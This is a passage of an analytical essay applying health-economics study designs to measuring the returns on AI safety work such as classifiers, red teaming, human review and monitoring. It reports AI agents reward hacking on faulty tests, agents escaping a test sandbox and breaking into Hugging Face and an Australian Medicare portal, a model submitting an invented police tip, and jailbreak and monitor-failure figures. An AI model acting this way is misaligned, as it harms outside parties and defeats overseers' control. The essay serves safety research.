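A study could test the security and alignment of the model that Anthropic trains in January, compare the results with those of its last model, and subtract the change at a lab that did not delay. The result would include more than the effect of the delay, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, as RogerDearnaley notes in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. One model gives only one observation, so the study could not separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of the delay, Anthropic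 would have to save a copy of its security systems and training plans as they stood in November and run the same tests on the November and January versions.

### The auditor deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will soon change safety work at several companies at once. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the audits can reduce risk by improving safety work but do not slow the race.

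A fixed date is useful to researchers because a company does not choose it in response to its own recent problems. But all the signatories face the same date, so none can serve as a control. Mistral and the Chinese labs did not sign, but they differ from the signatories in too many ways for the parallel-trends assumption to be believable.

The companies do differ in how much they have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams and have worked with outside evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If safety teams and auditors matter, safeguards should improve most at the companies that had the fewest. Economists can study Medicaid in a similar way, because states that already covered many poor adults before 2014 changed less. Since Nvidia mainly sells chips, there are only five labs to compare, and the effect would have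 to be very large to give a clear result.

Outsiders could still collect the data cheaply. For example, researchers could use comparable attacks in 2027 to repeat FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break each model's safeguards. Results from before September 29, when the companies signed, would be a better baseline than results from December, because a company that expects an auditor may improve its safeguards before the auditor arrives. The auditor deadline is only a month from the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, so researchers will hardly be able to distinguish the effect of having an auditor from that of the standards.

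## Experiments that vary a safety input

Accidents and deadlines seldom produce a good comparison group. Researchers can create one by assigning the input at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Health economists have done this with insurance, first for thousands of people and later for millions. AI researchers have started to run experiments on safety inputs, but few report what the input cost.

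### Three trials of health insurance

The research institute RAND ran the first large trial between 1971 and 1982. RAND randomly assigned 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members, to different insurance plans (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006, *The Health Insurance Experiment*). Some families got all their care free. Others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of each bill, up to a yearly limit that depended on their income and never exceeded $1,000.

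Spending on care was about 30 percent lower for families who paid 95 percent of the cost than for families who paid nothing, and on average their health was no worse. That looks like the flat of the curve, where extra spending adds little to health, but cost-sharing reduced effective care about as much as care that rarely helps, each by about a third. Among adults with free care, 28 percent saw a doctor at least once a year for a short illness that medicine treats very effectively, compared with 19 percent of those who shared the cost. For conditions where treatment rarely helps, the shares were 11 and 7 percent.

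The average also didn't show a benefit to the poorest and sickest 6 percent, who did better with free care on 4 of 30 measures. With that many measures, one or two would probably differ by chance, but the blood pressure result has a clear explanation. People with free care saw doctors more often, so doctors found and treated more cases of hypertension. Free care lowered diastolic pressure (the second of the two usual readings) by only 0.8 points across all adults, but by 3.5 points among poor people with hypertension. Brook and colleagues projected that free care would lower mortality among people with hypertension by about 10 percent.

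The trial also provides little evidence about emergencies like those in the newborn and ambulance studies, because it limited how much families paid. A family with a serious illness soon reached its limit and paid nothing after that, so the experiment mostly varied whether people went to the doctor in the first place.

In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for a limited number of Medicaid places, drawing about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. About two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, interviewed and examined 12,229 people in the Portland area, roughly half of them winners. Winning raised a person's chance of having Medicaid by only 24 percentage points, because many winners never applied or did not qualify. The researchers therefore divided each difference in outcomes between winners and losers by 0.24 to estimate the effect of coverage.

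| Outcome | Share among lottery losers | Change with Medicaid, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression | 30.0 percent | −9.2 | −16.7 to −1.6 |
| Medical bills above 30 percent of income | 5.5 percent | −4.5 | −8.3 to −0.7 |
| High blood pressure | 16.3 percent | −1.3 | −7.2 to +4.5 |
| High cholesterol | 14.1 percent | −2.4 | −7.8 to +2.9 |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1 percent | −0.9 | −4.4 to +2.6 |

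Medicaid raised yearly spending on a person's care by about $1,170, or 35 percent. It clearly reduced depression and financial strain, but none of the changes in physical health was statistically significant.

The confidence intervals are too wide for that to prove much. The data are consistent with Medicaid cutting high blood pressure by almost half. For diabetes, coverage raised the share of people taking medication by 5.4 percentage points. In clinical trials, such drugs lower glycated hemoglobin, the standard measure of long-term blood sugar, by about 1 point. The expected drop across the whole group was therefore about 0.05 points, which falls within the study's confidence interval of −0.09 to +0.11. Even if the drugs worked as well as in the trials, the study would probably have missed the effect. Detecting a change that small with 80 percent power would take about eight times as many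 people, or roughly 100,000.

Much of this weakness came from the winners who never enrolled. Dividing by 0.24 makes the random error about four times as large, so the study needed about 17 times as many people as it would have needed if every winner and no loser had Medicaid. Baicker and colleagues could still rule out large effects, such as a fall of more than 20 percent in people's predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke.

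A much larger trial did find an effect on deaths. The US tax agency had the budget to write to only 3.9 million of the 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, so it left out about 600,000 at random. The letters explained how to get insurance. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) found that they increased coverage over the next two years and reduced deaths among people aged 45 to 64. It estimated one fewer death for every 1,648 previously uninsured people in that age group who got a letter, a drop of about 0.06 percentage points in their death rate.

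If 1 percent of these people would otherwise have died within two years, a trial would need about 430,000 people who received a letter and as many who did not to detect that difference reliably. A trial the size of Oregon's would almost certainly have missed it, and a reader might have concluded that insurance does not save lives. An AI lab that doubles human review on a few teams for a month and sees no change has the same problem, and should ask how large an effect its trial could have missed.

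### Filters that became cheaper

Safeguard classifiers, the filters that were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms for eleven months, have some of the best published figures on both cost and effect of any AI safety input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic said at the time that, in automated tests, 86 percent of attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them.

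The classifiers therefore stopped about 3.4 of every 100 attempts for each 1 percent of compute they added. This is an average return, because the test compared the classifiers with no classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems that Anthropic built later. Testers tried to get the protected model to answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a serious flaw for each attack method that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

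| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cheap filter first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
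| Final version, with an even cheaper first stage | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The final version appears to be almost four times as hard to break as the oldest one, but all four intervals overlap. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the final version would do at least this well by chance about 15 percent of the time. Confirming a difference of this size would take about a million queries to each system. The researchers also did not assign testers to the systems at random. The systems protected different models, and the questions and payments to testers changed over time.

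The fall in cost is much better established. The final version needs 96.5 percent less computing power than the oldest of the four, with no sign of weaker protection. If that oldest system cost as much to run as the one from 2025, the final version adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running a model. In health economics terms, research raised the curve, so the same protection now takes less spending. If a lab looked only at its yearly spending on filters, this improvement would look like a large cut in its safety budget.

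Wrongful refusals did not fall at every step. The final version refused 0.050 percent of real traffic, up from 0.036 percent for the system before it, or about 140 more refusals per million conversations.

One of Anthropic's tests comes close to tracing a production function. The researchers replayed about 7,000 stored attack attempts and varied how often a first filter, which uses little computing power, passed a conversation on to a second filter that uses much more. The two filters together could stop more attacks than the second alone while using a hundredth of the computing power. A lab that ran the second filter on everything would thus have been well below the curve showing the best results attainable with each amount of computing power.

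That result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each filter's weight by checking which mix did best on the same attacks, and because stored attacks cannot adapt to a new defense as people do. The same work did find an input on the flat of the curve. The researchers trained the low-compute first stage on about a quarter of their examples because adding more did not improve it.

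### Hours of expert effort

Another measure of a safeguard is how long an attacker needs to break it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

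If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of breaking the safeguards rose from about $33 to more than $1,400. But the two models differed in many ways, and nobody has published what the stronger safeguards cost to build, so these figures don't show the marginal return on safeguard spending.

Even if it knew the cost, a lab would need to know how many attackers give up between 10 minutes and seven hours. A bored teenager may well give up, but the extra time would hardly matter to a state weapons program. People with less skill than the institute's experts may need far longer than seven hours, or never succeed. Depending on who is trying, an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours could therefore prevent much more harm than an increase from seven hours to 14, or much less.

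### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, tried a different input. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

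The effect looks larger when measured by the share of tasks that the model failed, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. If an attack requires success at five such tasks in a row, with one try at each, the chance of completing it falls from 61 to 35 percent. That chance would fall much less for an attacker who can retry each step.

Moonshot made the model's weights public in November. Users who run the model on their own computers can switch off any separate filter, but they would have to train the model further to give it knowledge it never learned. The value of the removal therefore depends on how much that extra training costs, which the test score does not measure. Moonshot has also not said how much it spent on the removal, including the work of sorting the data, or whether the model became worse at defending computers, which draws on much of the same knowledge.

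Two scores measure the effect of one large step. To learn whether removing the last of the material was worthwhile, Moonshot would have to train another version with, say, only half of it removed. It could use small models, although the results might not carry over to large ones.

### When catching a cheat is not enough

The most carefully designed experiments on safety inputs so far are about cheating among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main analysis of each experiment before running it.

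The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent after they had seen a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

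Vaid then tested an AI reviewer that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a catch rate of 99 percent. Yet of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labelled "rejected", 59 (about a third) went on to cheat themselves. The catch rate is a poor surrogate outcome for cheating by other agents, because a rejected cheat still shows them how to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

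Other experiments varied cheaper inputs, mostly with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Safety input | Agents who cheated without it | Agents who cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96 percent | 68 percent |
| A note from an honest agent in the record | 96 percent | 93 percent |
| A warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 64 percent | 21 percent |
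| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30 percent | 12 percent |

Where an honest agent posted its objection seems to have mattered a great deal. A note in the record made almost no difference to cheating, while a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule prevented two thirds of it. The comparison is not exact, because the automatic check had wrongly accepted the cheat only in the experiment with the note. The return on a warning also depended on whether the check had already made this mistake. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record gave the cheat no label, but 82 percent did after the same warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

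One experiment varied the amount of the input in steps, so its results can be plotted as a curve. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. The first warning prevented 49 cases and the second prevented 10. A third could have prevented at most 2, so this input reached the flat of the curve after only two warnings.

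In proportional terms, however, the second warning worked as well as the first, since each removed about four fifths of the remaining cheating. An exponential curve has this shape, and Gan and Jones both assumed one in their models without data. Vaid's three data points show that a lab can measure such a curve with 240 agents, but they are far from a test of Gan's and Jones's models because they concern cheating on programming problems.

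The results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings and reviewers would have shown no return with that model because there was no cheating to prevent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Real projects may have fewer or worse temptations to cheat. Vaid also gives no costs. A chat message costs almost nothing, but reviewing every submission may cost as much as some of the work itself.

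### How to read a discovery curve

Red teaming and evaluations are harder to test this way because what they immediately produce is information. The usual measure of their marginal return is the number of new problems that testers find in one more hour. A discovery curve plots the total number of distinct problems found against hours spent. Software engineers have used such curves since the 1970s to decide when to stop looking for bugs.

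A common formula is

F(t) = N(1 − e^(−kt)).

F(t) is the number of problems found after t hours, N is the number that the testers would eventually find, and k measures how quickly they find them. Suppose testers find 40 problems in their first 100 hours, 20 in the next 100 and 10 in the 100 after that. The number halves each time, so N is 80, and the testers should find 5 more problems in a fourth 100 hours. If an hour costs $100, the average cost of finding a problem rises from $250 in the first 100 hours to $2,000 in the fourth.

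A second method uses only the testers' reports. The chance that the next report describes a new problem is roughly the share of reports so far that describe a problem reported only once. If 30 of 200 reports describe such problems, the next report should have about a 15 percent chance of describing a new one. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during and after the Second World War.

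No AI lab appears to have published a discovery curve for red teaming, or a study that randomly assigned different amounts of it. The totals Cunningham and colleagues report are the nearest substitute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final classifier system and found one serious flaw, which at $100 an hour comes to about $174,000. Because they found only one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the cost per flaw runs from about $31,000 to almost $7 million, so the figure is little help in setting a budget.

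Cunningham and colleagues also report that the person who found this flaw needed 30 hours. That number is much less useful for estimating a marginal return because it leaves out more than 1,700 hours in which testers found nothing serious. The same problem affects their comparison of earlier systems. Four attacks that got all eight questions answered took an average of 27 hours to find on the oldest system, and the only such attack on the system that read questions and answers together took 100 hours. Both figures cover only the testers who succeeded and rely on those testers' own reports of their time.

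N is the number of problems that these testers can find with their skills, tools and ideas, so a flattening curve is good news only if N covers most of the problems that matter. If a model has 280 serious flaws and the testers know how to find 80 of them, the curve will flatten at 80, but the model will still be unsafe because the other 200 remain.

People in Anthropic's paid testing program sent its two-stage system 569,000 queries, and none of them found an attack that could get detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid program's result alone would have made further testing seem pointless.

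Paying testers for each flaw they find can also flatten the curve. As flaws become rare, testers have less reason to keep trying, and the most skilled may leave first. Discoveries per month will then fall faster than discoveries per hour, and weaker testers will work the remaining hours.

Fixed tests have a different limit, which is their maximum score. If a model already passes 99 percent of a test, more safety work can raise its score by at most one point, even if that work prevents a great deal of harm that the test does not cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that the company developed harder tests of its safeguards because the older ones were "nearing saturation".

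When testers are finding few new flaws, a lab can plant some to check whether few remain or the testers are missing them. If the lab puts 20 known weaknesses into a copy of the model and the testers find 18 but hardly anything else, few flaws of that kind are probably left. If they find only 6, the flat curve reflects the testers' limits more than the model's safety. The lab can also bring in people with different skills. If a new team finds 15 serious problems in its first 100 hours, after the old team had slowed to 5 per 100 hours, the old curve was misleading.

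Random assignment would give a cleaner estimate. A lab could split 60 testers at random into three groups of 20, give each tester 10, 20 or 40 hours with the same model, depending on the group, and stop them from sharing what they find. It could then compare how many different problems each group finds. Anthropic already tests several versions of a model during training, so it could also vary the hours from one version to the next. But versions of one model share many flaws, and a tester who has broken one version has a head start on the others.

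### A trial of human review

A lab could test the marginal return on human review much as Oregon tested Medicaid. Suppose it has 330 internal projects in which AI agents work on code and data, and reviewers spend one hour a week checking the agents' work on each project. The lab can afford to double the review time for half of the projects, so it chooses that half by lottery and doubles their review time for 12 weeks.

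The lab should assign extra review to whole projects rather than single agents. In Vaid's networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the lab reviewed only some agents in a project more closely, their better behavior could spread to the rest, and the two groups would look alike even if the review worked.

The outcome would be the share of agent sessions that contain an unauthorized action, such as using a password without permission or switching off a check. To avoid detection bias, the lab should draw 200 sessions at random from each project, in both groups, and have other people audit them. Vaid's method would keep the audit affordable. A program flags suspicious sessions, and readers who do not know which group a session belongs to check all the flagged ones and a random tenth of the rest. Vaid used AI models as readers, and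 a lab could do the same if people checked a sample of the models' judgments.

**Sample size.** Suppose that 2 percent of sessions contain an unauthorized action under the usual amount of review, and the lab wants to be able to detect a fall to 1.5 percent. By the power formula given earlier, a reduction of a quarter requires about 220 expected cases in the group with the usual review, or 11,000 sessions. But sessions in the same project resemble each other, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 from different projects. Statisticians multiply the sample by

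1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sessions from each project and ρ is the correlation between them. With 200 sessions and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 3. Each group then needs about 33,000 sessions, or 165 projects. The lab should estimate ρ and the 2 percent from a pilot, because a correlation of 0.02 would raise the number of projects to about 275 in each group.

The extra review would take 12 hours for each of 165 projects, or $198,000 at $100 an hour. If each project runs 5,000 sessions and the rate of unauthorized actions falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, the review prevents about 4,100 of them at about $48 each. Many of these would be trivial, so the lab should also report the result for severe ones, although it will have far fewer of them.

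The Oregon study illustrates the problem that arises if reviewers are too busy to do all the extra work. If they put in only half of the extra hours, the effect may be half as large, and the trial would need more than four times as many projects. The lab should therefore log the hours reviewers actually spend, but compare projects by the group the lottery assigned them to. Leaving out projects whose reviewers fell behind would undermine the random assignment, since those may be the projects with the most problems.

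Reviewers may also discover a weakness in one project and fix it in all of them. The lab should allow these fixes during the trial, record them, and treat its estimate of the benefit of extra review as a minimum, because the projects with less review will have benefited too.

**Stopping rule.** The lab could enroll half of the projects first and check their results before enrolling the rest. Using the ordinary 5 percent standard at both looks would raise the risk of a false positive to about 8 percent, because one could occur by chance at either look. The lab can keep the risk at 5 percent by stopping early only if the difference exceeds about 2.8 standard errors and, if the trial continues, requiring about 2 at the end. If an agent causes serious damage in any project, that project should get full review at once, whichever group it is in, but the analysis would still count it in its original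 group.

The lab also has to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a flat curve. If it found the same rate in both groups, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from a reduction of about 17 percent to an increase of about 21 percent. Suppose the lab would pay $120 to prevent one unauthorized action. Doubling the review would then be worthwhile if it cut the rate by 10 percent, and this trial could not rule out a cut of that size. Settling the question would take almost seven times as many projects, or about 1,100 in each group. Few labs are likely to have that many, but several labs could run the same trial and pool their results.

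## What incident investigations show about missing or misdirected safety work

Experiments on safety inputs are still rare, but labs have begun to publish detailed reviews of their own failures. These reviews are most like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. They can't measure a marginal return, but they can reveal that a safeguard was missing. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 are documented well enough to use this way.

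### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

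The company had missed earlier chances. In the technical report that OpenAI published in August, it describes three:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
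- On July 5, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired it and the tests resumed on July 7. Leaders of the response had not grasped what the message board meant, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's security monitoring therefore worked, but its response failed. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used this mainly on employees' coding agents rather than on research runs like these.

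OpenAI has since extended that software and estimates that the extended version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the extended software. Its main drawback is that it interrupts experiments.

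Another cheap fix would have been to remove the 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no model had ever solved. The test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. By removing them, though, OpenAI would have lost the chance to see a stronger model solve those that are merely hard.

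Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scoring program.

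*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* mostly covered the week of July 7 to 13 and left out OpenAI's own response, so what is known about the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Readers on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that these agents were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

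### A Medicare portal and a murder tip

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government learned of the intrusion 84 days later.

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, about 58 days after it happened, while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then took about 26 days to tell the government, in an email to a general inbox on September 10. The agency that runs the portal read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

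A different safety measure would have shortened each delay. Monitoring research runs could have shortened the 58-day delay. A named person with a list of government contacts could have shortened the 26-day delay at almost no cost. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for its handling of the case as well as for the intrusion.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the speed and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. A deadline that runs from the day of discovery would shorten only the second delay. A 15-day limit like California's would have shortened the 84 days by about 11. It might even discourage a lab from searching its old records, because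 the lab would have to report only what it found.

The third case did less harm but took longer to find. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented eyewitness account through the tip form. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody followed up on it. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

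Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. One more line of instructions might have prevented the tip. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This much broader remedy also protects against gaps in the instructions that nobody has noticed, but in the meantime the company learns less about how its models behave on real websites.

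The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw on an outside server or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact.

| Case | Time until the lab knew | Weak or missing input | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
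| Hugging Face | 9 days from the first intrusion | Response to alerts; monitoring of research runs | Wider monitoring; a rule to pause when in doubt |
| Medicare portal | About 58 days | Monitoring of research runs; a way to warn victims | Wider monitoring; new reporting procedures |
| Police tip | 72 days | Instructions about forms; monitoring of tests | No live internet access in internal evaluations for now |

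In August, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This safeguard is narrow and would probably have let the tip through in the police case, because the model was supposed to be on the internet.

### What a case report can prove

Case reports are good evidence when the outcome hardly ever occurs without the suspected cause. In 1961, doctors were able to link the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects from a small number of case reports because the defects were otherwise very rare. Similarly, the June 27 alert is enough to prove, without a control group, that OpenAI's response process had a gap, because the alert reached the right people and the run continued.

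It is much harder to say how much harm an input would prevent in general. All three cases involved agents that no one was monitoring closely enough. But if 90 percent of all agent runs were monitored that loosely, there would be a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that three randomly chosen incidents all came from such runs, even if closer monitoring prevented no harm.

Epidemiologists solve this problem with a case-control study, which compares the cases with a sample of people who did not fall ill. A lab could do the same. Suppose that 36 of its 40 recorded incidents came from unmonitored runs, and that 240 of 400 randomly chosen runs without incidents were also unmonitored. The odds of a run being unmonitored are 36 to 4 among the incidents and 240 to 160 among the ordinary runs, so the odds ratio is

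(36/4)/(240/160) = 6.

Because incidents are rare, this means they occurred about six times as often in unmonitored runs (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 17). The lab would need to log its incidents systematically, which METR has urged all AI companies to do, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would also have to consider why some runs were monitored. If it started by monitoring the agents least likely to cause incidents, the ratio would exaggerate the benefit of monitoring. Detection bias would understate it, since the lab will have missed more of the incidents in unmonitored runs.

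Some reviews do include a total number of runs, but the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate for all four was about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was much less likely.

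The rate is far higher if one counts only the dangerous situations. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent (confidence interval about 10 to 35 percent). This figure helps in deciding how to run such tests but is weak evidence about ordinary users.

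Hindsight also distorts case reports. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in a set of cases. For each case, some read that the patient had a temporary injury, while others read about the same care but with a permanent injury. The share who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

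Judging the June 27 decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, because in hindsight it looks like an obvious mistake. If a lab gets 1,000 such alerts a year and one leads to a break-in, pausing after every alert costs $500,000 per break-in prevented if each pause costs $500, and $20 million if each costs $20,000. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts or the cost of a pause, so it is unclear whether the rule would be worth the money.

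Incident reviews also leave out the failures that safeguards prevented. If a filter stops 95 of 100 attacks, investigators will study the five that succeeded and find that the filter failed in all of them. A lab that sets its budget by such reviews might replace a very good filter. It will also tend to spend on preventing a repeat of the latest incident and give no credit to safety work that prevented many others.

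### Tests for the wrong patients

The three cases suggest that some parts of a lab's work can lack basic protection while others get a great deal. Spending may then seem to achieve little on average because it goes to the wrong places. Two studies of medical testing show how researchers can detect such misdirected spending.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a 1 percent risk of a dangerous condition and 100 patients with a 20 percent risk. Doctors test 200 of the first group and 20 of the second, and find about six cases. If they test 80 more low-risk patients, they will find fewer than one additional case, and testing will seem to be on the flat of the curve. Testing the 80 remaining high-risk patients instead would find about 16 cases.

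The yield of a test is the share of tests that find what doctors are looking for. To learn whether tests go to the right patients, researchers predict each patient's risk from medical records, group patients by risk and compare the groups' yields. If doctors chose well, they would test high-risk patients before low-risk ones.

In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues applied this idea to CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, using the records of Medicare patients in American emergency departments. Doctors differed widely in how often they ordered the scan for similar patients, and those who ordered more scans found clots in a smaller share of them, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But doctors also gave the wrong weight to some risk factors when choosing whom to scan. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that these errors lowered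 the yield, the share of scans that find a clot, by a third. If the yield is 6 percent, for example, choosing the right patients would raise it to 9 percent with the same number of scans. They calculated that scanning the wrong patients did more harm than scanning too many.

Nobody knows what a scan would have found in a patient who did not have one. Doctors may also see things that never enter the records, so a patient who looks high-risk on paper may have looked well in person. Abaluck and colleagues dealt with this using a statistical model based on differences between doctors. A cautious doctor would scan some patients whom another doctor would not, and those patients provide information about people near the borderline.

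Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) checked this more directly in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of testing for heart attacks. They trained an algorithm to predict risk from the records of emergency patients at a large hospital. For tested patients, they measured yield as the share who then received a stent or bypass surgery. For untested patients, they tracked later heart problems and deaths. Many patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk went home untested and soon had serious heart problems or died, so the doctors' decisions cannot be explained just by information the algorithm lacked. Doctors also tested many patients rated as low-risk, who got no benefit.

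The study also used chance assignment, since some emergency shifts test more patients than others and patients do not choose their shift. Among the patients at highest predicted risk, deaths over the following year were about a third lower for those who arrived during the shifts that tested the most. Across all patients, those who arrived during shifts that tested more did no better on average, so the average alone would have suggested that testing was on the flat of the curve.

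In an earlier version of their paper, based on Medicare data, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that a little over half of expensive heart tests were wasted. Yet about 43 percent of the possible gains from better testing would come from testing patients whom doctors had missed. A hospital that only cut its testing budget would get none of those gains and could make matters worse, because doctors who test less also drop some of the valuable tests.

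Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. People who plan safety tests could make the same mistake, for instance by repeatedly testing for the harms that are easiest to imagine.

### Saturated tests and unexamined systems

Some of Anthropic's older safeguard tests were close to saturation, the point where models score near the maximum and another run adds little information.

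The variance of a pass-or-fail task's result roughly measures how informative the task can be. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model passes. It is greatest, at 0.25, when the model is as likely to pass as to fail. At a pass rate of 99 percent it is 0.0099, about 25 times lower, and it is zero when every model passes or every model fails. The 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's hacking test therefore had the same weakness as a saturated test, because they used computing power without helping to distinguish one model from another.

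While labs repeated such tests, other systems went unexamined. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, for example, ran without their weapons classifiers for eleven months. An outside review that works only from a company's own report, like the one by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, can hardly find a gap like this, because the company can't describe a system it has overlooked.

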